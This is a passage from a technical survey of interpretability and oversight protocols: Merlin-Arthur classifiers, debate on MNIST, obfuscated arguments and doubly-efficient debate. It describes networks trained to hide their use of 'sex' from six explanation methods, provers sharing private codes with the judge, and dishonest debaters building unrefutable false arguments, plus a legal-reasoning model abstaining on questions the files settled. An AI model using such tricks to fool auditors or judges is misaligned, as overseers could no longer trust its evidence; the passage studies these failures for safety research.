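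In the second row, Merlin and Arthur use a code like the one with the sea and the sky. Merlin shows education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur can tell the person's sex from which feature he sees. Morgana can reverse the code because everyone's data includes both features. When Wäldchen and colleagues required a soundness of at least 90%, the code stopped working. Merlin then had to reveal "sex" or, under the higher penalty, lose most of the accuracy. The resulting accuracy of 0.45 is slightly worse than a coin toss, which is possible because Arthur may also answer "don't know".

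The 71% in the last row is consistent with the theory. Relationship status is informative about sex, so Merlin can show it without using a code, and an auditor would see it.

Merlin could show only one attribute, which makes hiding discrimination harder than it might be in practice. Wäldchen and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on the data without "sex", and it predicted sex with 75% accuracy, mostly from education and working hours. A Merlin who could show several attributes together might therefore discriminate without showing "sex" and still be sound.

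This dataset would also have allowed a stricter test of the theorem. Morgana had only one of about a dozen attributes to show, so she could have tried them all, which would have made her perfect. The number of features per person would have limited κ to about a dozen. The experiment instead used optimisers for both provers and estimated neither κ nor α. Even with κ = 11, perfect completeness and a perfect Morgana, a soundness of 90% guarantees a precision of only 0.48.

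For comparison, Wäldchen and colleagues tried to manipulate six standard explanation methods: Integrated Gradients, Saliency, DeepLift, DeepShap, Guided Backpropagation and Input × Gradient. Each method scores how much every attribute contributed to a network's output. When an ordinary network predicted sex with "sex" among its inputs, all six methods gave that attribute the highest score. They then trained a new network to fool each method, with a penalty for a high score on "sex" and a reward for high scores on other attributes. Every new network still predicted sex with over 98% accuracy, but none of the methods gave "sex" a high score.

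This is a serious failure, since the networks could hide the attribute while losing almost no accuracy. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the Merlin-Arthur classifier resists manipulation only if someone also measures soundness, and the six methods have no corresponding check. Without the soundness requirement, Merlin hid "sex" just as easily. Each manipulated network also had to fool only one method, so an auditor who applied all six might still have noticed a problem.

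### Concepts instead of pixels

The Berlin research group behind much of this work finished its project on Merlin-Arthur classifiers in March 2026. The project page, IOL's *Expanding Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, lists only one publication that extends the classifier to more complex images. That publication is on the Neural Concept Verifier, whose provers select concepts instead of pixels.

For photographs, Turan and colleagues get the concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP scores how well a photograph matches each of 10,000 common words and phrases, and each prover selects 32 of these scores for Arthur. For CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-generated images of simple objects, another pretrained model describes the objects, and each prover selects 12 of the 64 parts of the description. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that receives all the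 concepts, without provers.

| Dataset | Completeness, pixels | Completeness, concepts | Soundness, pixels | Soundness, concepts | Accuracy with all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 15.3% | 83.3% | 96.3% | 99.99% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes) | 35.1% | 67.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 77.1% |
| COCOLogic (logical rules about photographs) | 42.6% | 75.4% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 81.4% |
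| CLEVR-Hans3 (3 classes) | 96.6% | 98.9% | 99.99% | 100% | 98.1% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (7 classes) | 97.6% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 97.8% |

On CIFAR-100, the pixel version has high soundness but only 15% completeness. An Arthur that often abstains can easily produce this pattern, so the soundness figure means little by itself.

Much of the increase from 15% to 83% probably comes from CLIP. The pixel version of Merlin shows 32 of the 1,024 pixels, about 3% of the image, whereas each concept score is a large pretrained model's summary of the whole image. The last column is a better guide to how much the game itself reduces accuracy. Restricting Arthur to 32 selected concepts lowers accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-100 and 10 on ImageNet.

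Morgana was again necessary for soundness. When Turan and colleagues set γ to 0, completeness stayed high but soundness fell to 38% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on ImageNet. Even a small positive γ restored soundness with almost no loss of completeness. The trade-off was better than on MNIST, where small masks forced a choice between high completeness and high soundness.

Theorem 2.11 covers only two classes, so Turan and colleagues apply it once for each class, treating all the others as a single class. For "candle", the completeness error is how often Arthur fails to answer "candle" when Merlin shows him concepts from an image of a candle. The soundness error is how often Morgana makes him answer "candle" for an image of something else. Each class has its own κ, α and imbalance B. This gives a separate guarantee for each class, but no direct guarantee about Arthur's choice among all of them.

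Turan and colleagues call the theory a "theoretical lens" and don't claim to certify their classifiers. They estimate neither κ nor α, and their results would be too weak for a useful guarantee even if both were 1. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the average precision would have to exceed 99% to guarantee any information, but the theorem can't guarantee a precision above 83% for a class with 83% completeness.

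Precision is also uninformative with CLIP's continuous scores. Another image contains Merlin's feature only if it has exactly the same scores on all 32 selected concepts, which practically never happens. Precision within a collection is therefore trivially high, whether or not the concepts are good evidence. The concepts for CLEVR-Hans are discrete and do recur, so one could estimate precision there, but Turan and colleagues don't report it.

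The selected concepts often make sense to a person. For images of cowboy hats, the most frequent were "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". But for candles they included "yen" and "cover", even though Turan and colleagues chose these classes as examples where the concepts were clearly meaningful. They acknowledge that the quality varies across ImageNet's thousand classes.

Another experiment tested the Neural Concept Verifier on a version of CLEVR-Hans in which an irrelevant attribute, such as a grey cube, accompanies a class in the training images but not in the test images. When all the training images had this flaw, the verifier reached 94.2% on the three-class test, slightly less than the 95.0% of a nonlinear classifier that saw all the concepts. With 105 clean images, about 1% of the training set, the verifier reached 97.1% and the classifier 94.8%.

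The theory suggests that this happens because grey cubes are perfectly precise evidence for a class when they occur only in that class's training images, which leaves Morgana no image in which to misuse them. A few clean images give her that opportunity. An adversary can therefore make better use of counterexamples in the data, but it can't supply missing ones.

### Language models that answer from documents

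The other main application is to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Deiseroth and colleagues train Arthur, the language model, on the complete document and on two other versions, one with 60% of the text hidden by Merlin and one with 60% hidden by Morgana. Merlin's version has half of the weight in Arthur's loss, and the other two have a quarter each. On Morgana's version, either the right answer or "Reject" counts as correct, because she sometimes fails to remove the evidence.

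The effect on soundness was largest on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts and always have an answer in the document. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary fine-tuning reduced soundness from 35% to 26%, while Merlin-Arthur training raised it to 90%. The model had learned to abstain without any human-labelled examples of unanswerable questions. It also withheld some answers it could have given, so completeness was 90%, compared with 98% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on complete documents was 83%, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning.

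Deiseroth and colleagues turn these errors into a measure of information, using only questions that the model answers correctly from the complete document. Their score is 1 − H_b(p), where p is the precision that the theorem guarantees when κ, α and B are all set to 1. They estimate neither κ nor α. Restricting the test to questions that the model gets right separates its use of evidence from its general ability, but the score then doesn't apply to questions where the model hallucinates even when given the evidence.

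The published scores don't always follow from the published errors. For Llama-3.2-1B on another benchmark, TriviaQA, completeness is 99% and soundness is 91% after both kinds of training. The formula gives 0.55 for the corresponding errors, but the reported scores are 0.03 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.29 after Merlin-Arthur training. Rounding can't explain differences this large, so the errors are better evidence of improvement than the scores.

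A more basic problem is that a model that had memorised the answers could get a perfect score without reading the document. It would answer correctly from both Merlin's and Morgana's versions, and this definition of soundness counts a correct answer as a success. Parcalabescu's blog post describes a stricter definition from a later version of the work, under which Arthur must abstain on Morgana's version. This closes the loophole, provided that Morgana has really removed the evidence.

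With the stricter definition, Parcalabescu reports scores of 0.55 to 0.6 in five of six settings, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. These scores still do not measure κ. The only evidence about α is that the provers' choices agreed closely with an exhaustive search.

Parcalabescu's company, Aleph Alpha, also tested a 30-billion-parameter model on German environmental law, using the files of a hydrogen pipeline project. The model had been trained on unrelated data with a reinforcement learning version of the game. It had to classify each of 100 legal conditions as satisfied, not satisfied or left open by the facts. The files left 22 conditions open, and the model identified 20 of them, compared with 11 for the same model trained without the game. Three of the four frontier models tested in August 2026 identified 16 each, and Claude Opus 5 identified 6.

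A model that always abstained would recognise all 22 conditions that the files left unsettled, so the answers on the other 78 matter too. The trained model gave 5 wrong verdicts and Claude Opus 4.8 gave 15, yet Opus 4.8 was the most accurate overall. The trained model must therefore have abstained on at least ten conditions that the files did settle. That may suit a lawyer, because a confident mistake can do more harm than an unnecessary "don't know". But each model answered each question only once, and Aleph Alpha was testing its own method. Neither prover took part, so the results are evidence about the model's caution but don't estimate κ or α.

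## Debate over features, where the judge sees both sides at once

In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, Arthur judges evidence from one prover at a time. A debate can use the same kind of evidence, but the judge sees what both provers have shown before deciding. Irving and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits in 2018, in a small first experiment presented with their debate proposal.

### The pixel debate

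Two agents see an MNIST digit that is hidden from the judge. One names the true digit and the other a false one. They take turns revealing single pixels until the judge has four or six, and the judge decides which claim fits the pixels better. The agents can't lie about a pixel's value, but they choose which pixels to show, and they may show only pixels that aren't black. In OpenAI's account of the experiment, the full image stands for more information than people can take in, and each pixel stands for a point made in a discussion.

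Irving and colleagues first trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise digits from randomly chosen non-black pixels, then left it fixed. They didn't train it together with the agents because that would require knowing the right answers, and debate is supposed to work without them. Arthur, by contrast, learns alongside the provers from labelled images.

The agents had no training. Before each move, an agent used Monte Carlo tree search to try 10,000 continuations, concentrating on the promising ones, and ran the judge on the result of each. This play is strong but not optimal, because an image with 100 non-black pixels allows more than 850 billion sequences of six pixels. The search can easily cover the last move, which has only 95 options.

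The table gives the judge's accuracy on random pixels and the honest agent's win rate in debate.

| Pixels | Accuracy on random pixels | First to move | Honest wins, liar uncommitted | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | honest agent | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | honest agent | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

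In the last column, the liar has to name a wrong digit before either player reveals a pixel. Irving and colleagues played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any succeeded. Averaged over the two orders of play, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

An uncommitted liar names no digit and wins if the judge prefers any wrong one. This version is easier to compare with random pixels because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both cases. The gain is much smaller, at 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. When the honest agent moves first with four pixels, it does hardly better than random selection. Commitment helps because an honest agent who knows that the lie is "9" can look for pixels that rule out a 9. Without commitment, the liar can switch to any digit that the earlier pixels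 haven't ruled out.

Commitment also reduces the advantage of moving second, from 14 points to 3 with six pixels. The advantage exists because the last agent to move can respond to everything without facing a response itself. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose using it as a warning sign, since a debate whose result changes a lot when the order is swapped is probably not a reliable guide to the truth. Irving and colleagues suggest having the agents move simultaneously, or running two debates on each question with the order reversed.

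Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. An honest agent could refute this by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules don't allow agents to show black pixels. These failures are probably due to the restriction on evidence rather than to debate itself.

In the experiment, which used one judge and one very simple dataset, the honest agent usually won against a strong search. Since Irving and colleagues decided in advance which agent would be honest, the experiment doesn't show that agents trained by debate would learn to be honest. They also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The players could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. If one player lies about a pixel's colour, the other can reveal it and win, so leaving it hidden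 amounts to conceding the point. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they only played it informally.

### Repetitions and extensions

Other researchers repeated the digit experiment on a smaller sample and got similar results. The second agent's advantage was very large when the search was weak but mostly disappeared when the search was strong, so imperfect play may explain some of the advantage in the table. The honest agent won somewhat less often on images of clothing, which have more non-black pixels to search through.

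Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, applied the design to sepsis treatment. Two agents argue for different treatments by revealing, between them, six of a patient's 44 features. A model of a human judge then scores both treatments from all six at once. These verdicts formed part of the reward for training a treatment policy. The resulting policy performed almost as well medically as one trained without debate, and the judge strongly preferred its decisions. Rewards based on six features worked about as well as rewards from a judge that saw all 44. This is good evidence that the agents select what the judge needs, but it doesn't show how much information any single feature carries.

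Debate can also explain an existing classifier. In *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (2022) and *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025), agents argue about a classifier's output using its internal features. Kori and colleagues measure how faithful the resulting explanations are, but they don't prove a bound on the information in the features.

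The evidence in all these debates is real, although selected. Irving and colleagues consider real evidence essential, because nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin is never revealed. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) relaxes this condition. Two small vision-language models debate a question about an image, and a language model that can't see the image judges from their descriptions and arguments. The models debate only when they disagree, and each defends the answer it gave.

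On these disputed questions, the weakest model was right 31% of the time by itself. The judge was right 47% of the time when this model argued alone and 59% when it debated the other models. For the strongest model, the figures were 55%, 60% and 61%, so a second debater added almost nothing. The judge could compare the two descriptions but could not check either against the image, so the results reflect the persuasiveness of the arguments more than the evidence.

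### A correct verdict from uninformative features

None of these experiments measured whether the individual features were informative. Wäldchen and colleagues show with a counterexample that accurate verdicts in a debate don't guarantee informative features. In their dataset of number pairs, two of the numbers occur in only one class, so the version here joins the ends of the sequence into a ring, which leaves six inputs.

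| Input | Class | Merlin shows in a debate | Merlin shows when Arthur judges one feature | Can Morgana fool Arthur with one feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | −1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| [3, 4] | −1 | 3 | 3 | no |
| [5, 6] | −1 | 5 | nothing works | yes |
| [3, 2] | 1 | 2 | nothing works | yes |
| [5, 4] | 1 | 4 | 5 | no |
| [1, 6] | 1 | 6 | 6 | no |

Each prover may show one feature, which is a single number. Every number occurs in exactly two inputs, one from each class. For example, 3 occurs in [3, 4] and in [3, 2]. So every feature has precision 0.5 and zero mutual information with the class.

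In a debate, Arthur can still be right every time. Merlin shows the number whose successor is also in the input, counting 1 as the successor of 6. If Arthur sees two different numbers, he looks up the only input that contains both. If he sees only one, he assumes that the other number in the input is its successor.

Take the input [3, 4]. Merlin shows 3, and Morgana has three options:

- She shows 4. Only [3, 4] contains both numbers, so Arthur answers −1.
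- She also shows 3. Arthur assumes that the other number is 4 and answers −1.
- She shows nothing. Arthur again assumes 4 and answers −1.

The same reasoning works for the other five inputs, so both errors are zero. If Theorem 2.11 applied to debate, it would guarantee a precision of 1, but the true precision is 0.5.

Wäldchen and colleagues find that if Arthur has to judge each feature by itself, without knowing who sent it, the best he and Merlin can do is ε_c = ε_s = 1/3. In the ring, Arthur can accept 2 and 3 as evidence for class −1, accept 5 and 6 as evidence for class 1, and answer "don't know" to 1 and 4. He then fails on one of the three inputs in each class. On [3, 2], he takes both numbers as evidence for the wrong class, so Merlin can't convince him of the right one and Morgana can fool him with either number.

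The asymmetric feature correlation κ is 2. The numbers 2 and 3 occur in separate inputs of class −1 but together in the one input [3, 2] of class 1. Each is therefore in half of the relevant inputs in the first class and all of them in the second. No set of features can give a higher value, because no input contains more than two. With α = B = 1, the bound is

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − 1/3 − (2 · 1/3) / (1 − 1/3 + 2 · 1/3) = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

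This is true, since the precision is 1/2, but it is too low to be useful. Judging features one at a time has the advantage that an auditor can tell from the large errors that something is wrong, whereas the debate appears perfect.

The difference arises because Morgana can hide the 2 in [3, 2] only when Arthur judges her feature alone. She then shows him only the 3, so that he mistakes the input for [3, 4]. In a debate, Merlin shows him the 2 as well.

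### How far the counterexample reaches

Debate gets all six inputs right in this example and the single-feature game only four, so anyone who just wants correct answers should prefer debate here. The theorems about which hard questions debate can decide also concern only the verdict. The problem arises when someone uses the evidence afterwards. An auditor who sees Merlin show 3 and Arthur correctly answer −1 might wrongly conclude that 3 indicates class −1.

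The verdict doesn't certify the evidence as a whole either, even if the auditor looks at both features together. Features can be good evidence jointly, as "not" and "bad" are in a film review, where they are more informative together than separately. This is the case if Morgana shows 4, because 3 and 4 together determine the class. But if she repeats the 3 or shows nothing, the debate contains only a 3, which is worthless as evidence. Arthur still answers correctly because he and Merlin share a private code in which a lone number stands for a pair.

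This suggests restricting the judge. The judge in the pixel debate was trained on random pixels before it interacted with the agents, so it couldn't develop a code with either of them. Kovařík and Carey analyse an ideal version of such a judge, which is given the frequency of each feature combination in each class and updates on the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. Shown only a 3, this judge would assign both classes equal probability, and Merlin could no longer win on [3, 4] if Morgana stayed silent.

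With such a judge, balanced classes and a Morgana who may always pass, Merlin can be sure of winning only if his features favour the right class. The precision of the feature he shows, or of all his features jointly if he shows several, must be above 0.5. If Morgana could not pass or repeat, she would have to reveal the 4 herself, and the counterexample would work even with this judge.

Kovařík and Carey give an example of how this reduces the judge's accuracy. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of K features equal 1, where each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The judge learns nothing about the answer until all K features are revealed. A liar will spend every turn on irrelevant features, so the honest debater needs K turns to reveal them all. With one turn fewer, the judge still assigns probability 1/2 to each answer.

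The ideal judge also needs a correct model of the data, a requirement the Merlin-Arthur classifier was designed to avoid. A network trained on random pixels only approximates such a model, and the debaters search for pixels where the approximation is poor. Alternatively, one could test Arthur both in debate and on Morgana's features alone. In the example, he would then take a lone 4 from [3, 4] as a sign of [5, 4] and name the wrong class. This test would expose the code, but it would also bring back the single-feature game.

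The other option is to restrict the data. If the features are independent within each class, Kovařík and Carey show that evidence simply adds up:

log [P(1 | z₁, z₂) / P(−1 | z₁, z₂)] = log [P(1) / P(−1)] + Σ log [P(zᵢ | 1) / P(zᵢ | −1)].

Under independence, a feature that is equally common in both classes contributes nothing, even when combined with another such feature. This excludes the example, where a 3 in class −1 always comes with a 4. The order of play also doesn't matter under independence, because each debater just shows the strongest evidence for its own side.

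Independence also prevents private codes from working. If no feature is informative and all are independent within each class, every combination of features has the same probability in both classes. Morgana can then show what Merlin would have shown if the same input had belonged to the other class. Arthur receives the same two features whichever class the input belongs to and doesn't know who sent which, so he can only guess the class.

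But this assumption made Chang and colleagues' theorem inapplicable to real text, and it is no more realistic for the pixels of a digit. A weaker condition that could also exclude the example is a limit on how much more features reveal together than separately. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that debate needs a stronger restriction on Arthur or the data to have a bound like theirs, but they leave open which restriction would be enough.

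## Debaters with unlimited and with limited computing power

The best-known theorem about debate assumes that both debaters play optimally. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a *polynomial-time* algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They proved that debate before a suitable judge of this kind can decide any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

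One such problem is checking a claim about the number of primes below 2ⁿ. Testing one number is quick, but there are 2ⁿ of them. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count in each half of the range. Bob points to a half whose count he says is false, Alice splits that half in two, and so on until one number remains. The judge then tests whether it is prime.

Suppose the range is 0 to 15, which contains six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and Alice says that there are seven.

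| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 | 2 in 8–11, 1 in 12–15 | 8–11 |
| 8–11 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 8–9, 1 in 10–11 | 8–9 |
| 8–9 | 0 | 1 | 8 is not prime, 9 is prime | 9 |

The judge finds that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins. Alice's two counts must add up to the count in dispute, so if that count is false, at least one of the two is also false, and Bob can challenge it. If she had answered six and divided the range truthfully, Bob could have challenged any part without reaching a false claim. Whichever side is honest can therefore win. The debate takes n rounds, so 100 rounds are enough for a range of about 10³⁰ numbers.

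The general proof uses a standard theorem, that we can write every problem in PSPACE in the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where q is the question, H is a polynomial-time algorithm, and the number of moves x₀, x₁, … is polynomial. The symbols ∃ and ∀ mean "there is" and "for every". Let H be the judge, and let Alice and Bob take turns choosing the moves. The formula then means that Alice has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second one, and so on until H decides for her. This is what it means to have a winning strategy. If the true answer is "no", the formula is false and Bob has a winning strategy instead. With one statement from Alice and no reply, the same scheme covers only NP.

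The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits to decide any problem that debate can efficiently decide. Alice writes out every step of the judge's own computation, Bob gives the position of one error, and the judge checks that step. If the computation is a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits for the position and 3 more for the gate's output and its two inputs.

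### What the theorem assumes

In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half has the false count. The best known algorithm for counting primes takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 10³⁰ for n = 200. Optimal play at that size is far beyond any real machine, although the judge's task is easy. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies, and they don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

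The proof for unlimited debaters doesn't use Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because an unlimited Bob finds any refutation that exists. A limited Bob may not find it, so the claim becomes a separate assumption. The debaters must also be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both sides. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, so that Bob would easily notice an intentional lie, even if he couldn't prove it to the judge.

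The judge in the theorem applies H without error, whereas people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that there is some threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' ability limits debate. Whether people are above it is an empirical question. They may not be when, for example, a debate about a long proof comes down to a single inference about mathematical objects they have never heard of.

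Finally, training has to find the winning strategies. Irving and colleagues describe how it could go in circles, with both agents learning to be honest, forgetting how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one of them starting to lie again and winning for a while. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn the judge's rule from the verdicts. In some of its examples, learning is impossible if the debaters oppose each other but takes only a constant number of mistakes if they cooperate.

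They also show that a few wrong verdicts by the judge can cause the learner to make many times as many mistakes. For every constant d > 1, there is a problem on which the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge can be wrong in k debates, every learner makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes when k is large.

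### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Debates between people have cast doubt on the assumption that lies are easy to refute. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a 2019 OpenAI project on how people could get correct answers from experts in subjects they don't know. The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters were often evasive or ambiguous, so the researchers changed the rules to prevent this. For example, a debater could question an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, which made it harder for the opponent to reinterpret a statement later.

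In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe a tactic they had no remedy for, the *obfuscated argument*. This is a long argument for a false answer that contains a few wrong steps, but neither debater knows which ones. To build one, Alice picks a claim that supports her answer and has about a 50% chance of being true even if her answer is false. She then defends both the claim and its connection to her answer in the same way.

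A version in formal logic shows why this works. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement G that neither debater can decide, and argues:

1. G is true.
2. If G is true, then F is true.

Step 1 (G) and step 2 (if G, then F) together imply F. Because F is false, step 1 is wrong if G is false, and step 2 is wrong if G is true. They can't both be wrong, since in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Alice can now use another undecided statement to split each step into two. After ten rounds of splitting she has 1,024 steps, and exactly one is false.

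Bob may know for independent reasons that F is false, but he can't tell which step to challenge. If he guesses at each split, he reaches the false step with probability 1/1,024. If the judge accepts any argument in which nobody has found a flaw, Bob loses this debate 99.9% of the time, although he would be certain to win it with unlimited computing power.

If the judge instead declared a draw whenever one side insisted that there was a flaw somewhere, a dishonest Bob could force a draw against an honest Alice by saying this about a long argument that is entirely correct. The judge could hardly tell her argument from an obfuscated one, because every step of hers is correct and so is nearly every step of the obfuscated one. Checking all 1,024 steps would distinguish them, but Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can do this can have the debaters write out their whole arguments and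 doesn't need the debate.

As far as the researchers could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied, including problems about an iceberg and a ball on a string. Honest arguments were also long, with around 30 steps before they were half complete, and one error could invalidate them too. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to decide for the honest side. This is good evidence that the problem occurs outside cryptography, but it comes from a small group of debaters and one kind of question. Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

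Making the debaters equally strong doesn't help, because Alice doesn't have to find the flaw in her own argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but finding its factors is much harder. Suppose Alice argues that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he factored the number. As long as neither debater can do this, Alice can easily make a false argument that Bob can't refute. The subset-sum dataset has the same structure, since Merlin could easily show features that Morgana could not feasibly find. Access to Alice's activations would not help Bob either, because she doesn't know where the flaw is.

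Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, so his failure to find a factor means little. But they found no similar warning sign in the physics arguments. They conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, we can trust only answers to problems in *MA*, the class of problems for which a prover can write a polynomial-length proof that a polynomial-time judge, who may toss coins, can check. Researchers believe this class is much smaller than PSPACE.

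### Human judgement as an oracle

Later work studies how little human judgement a debate needs if the honest debater has limited computing power. It models human judgement as a *judgement oracle*, a black box that takes an l-bit question z and returns O(z), which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A question might be whether a contract clause is clear, which people can often decide without being able to state the rule they use.

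The debaters may also query the oracle, but in practice they do this by predicting what a person would answer. Only the judge's queries require real people, so the aim is to keep the number of those queries small.

The oracle gives debate an advantage over single-prover proofs. Chen and colleagues explain that classical interactive proofs can handle all of PSPACE with one prover, but only if the computation has an exact mathematical description, which a black-box oracle lacks. If a result depends on each of a million oracle answers, a verifier with one untrusted prover would have to check them all. In debate, the second prover can point out a wrong answer.

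Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then check a sample of the answers. In one of their protocols, which assumes a polynomial-time prover, the verifier needs O(1/ε) queries, or roughly a hundred for ε = 1%.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring less of the honest debater. The tasks consist of following a set of instructions M for T steps, where T is polynomial in the length of the input x. One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, exclude those with clear flaws, and combine the results of the rest. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires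 human judgement, so this step queries the oracle.

Alice claims that the instructions lead to the answer "yes", meaning M(x) = 1, and Bob denies it. Completeness means that if the answer is "yes", an honest Alice beats any Bob with probability at least c = 1 − ε_c. Soundness means that if the answer is "no", no Alice beats an honest Bob with probability above s = ε_s, where c > 1/2 > s.

The honest debater must run in polynomial time, but the dishonest one may have unlimited computing power. The protocol is *doubly efficient* because the honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself, and the judge needs far less.

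If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out a transcript of all T steps, including a predicted answer for each oracle query.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries that it depends on.
3. The judge reads these entries and checks this one step, with at most one query to the oracle. If the step is right Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

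If the true answer is "yes", an honest Alice writes a correct transcript, and Bob can't find a wrong step in it. If the true answer is "no", any transcript that ends in "yes" contains an error. Bob finds the first error by following the instructions himself and comparing the two transcripts. The first entry where they differ is a wrong step by Alice, because all the earlier entries agree. Both error probabilities are therefore zero.

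The honest debater needs O(T log T) time and the judge O(l log T), so a review with a million steps still needs at most one human answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a protocol closer to the prime-counting game, in which Alice gives the state of the computation at its halfway point and Bob chooses which half to dispute. The judge must then read more, in proportion to the memory the computation uses.

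Alice can't win with an obfuscated argument in this protocol, even if she is much stronger than Bob, because Bob can check every step. So Chen and colleagues' objection that debate needs two equally able models doesn't apply. But the honest debater must carry out the whole computation without error. Suppose Alice predicts human answers correctly 99.9999% of the time and her transcript has a million queries. If her errors are independent, the transcript has only about a 37% chance of containing no errors. If it does contain one, Bob can point to it and win, even if the error didn't change the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may assume the debaters are too accurate, and leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

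The guarantee is also limited by the accuracy of the human oracle. If people consistently miss a certain kind of flaw in studies, the correct transcript includes their mistakes, and Alice wins by predicting them. Human answers are used only during training. Once the system is in use, people trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects, so they depend on training to have produced a Bob who still looks for errors.

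### When human answers vary

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. A *stochastic oracle* models this by answering "yes" to a question z with some probability, independently each time. Alice could exploit this by choosing outcomes that each look plausible alone but are extremely unlikely as a sequence. Irving and colleagues had already noticed this problem in simulations with random events.

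Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having both debaters contribute to each random outcome. At every step:

1. Alice states the probability p̂ that the next entry in the transcript is 1.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, without having seen the other's.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. The entry is 1 if the result is at most p̂, and otherwise 0.
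4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that p̂ is wrong.

If either debater chooses a number uniformly at random, the result in step 3 is also uniformly random, so a dishonest opponent can't influence it. If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks the oracle the question many times, and Alice wins if the share of "yes" answers is close enough to p̂. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides the winner. In the caffeine review, Alice might estimate that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a study. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them find one.

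The judge can only estimate a probability from samples, so Alice can misstate every probability slightly without much risk. To stop these small errors from adding up to a wrong answer, the instructions must satisfy a *Lipschitz condition*. M is K-Lipschitz if, for every other oracle O′,

sup_x |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

M^O(x) is the result of following the instructions on input x with oracle O, and sup means the largest value over all inputs or questions. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ.

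For example, suppose people are asked once about each of a contract's 100 clauses, and the contract passes only if they approve all of them. If they are certain to approve every clause, the contract passes with probability 1. If they approve each with probability 0.99, it passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A change of 0.01 in the probability of approving each clause changes the result by 0.63, so K is at least 63. If the instructions were instead to ask about one clause chosen at random, K would only have to be slightly above 1.

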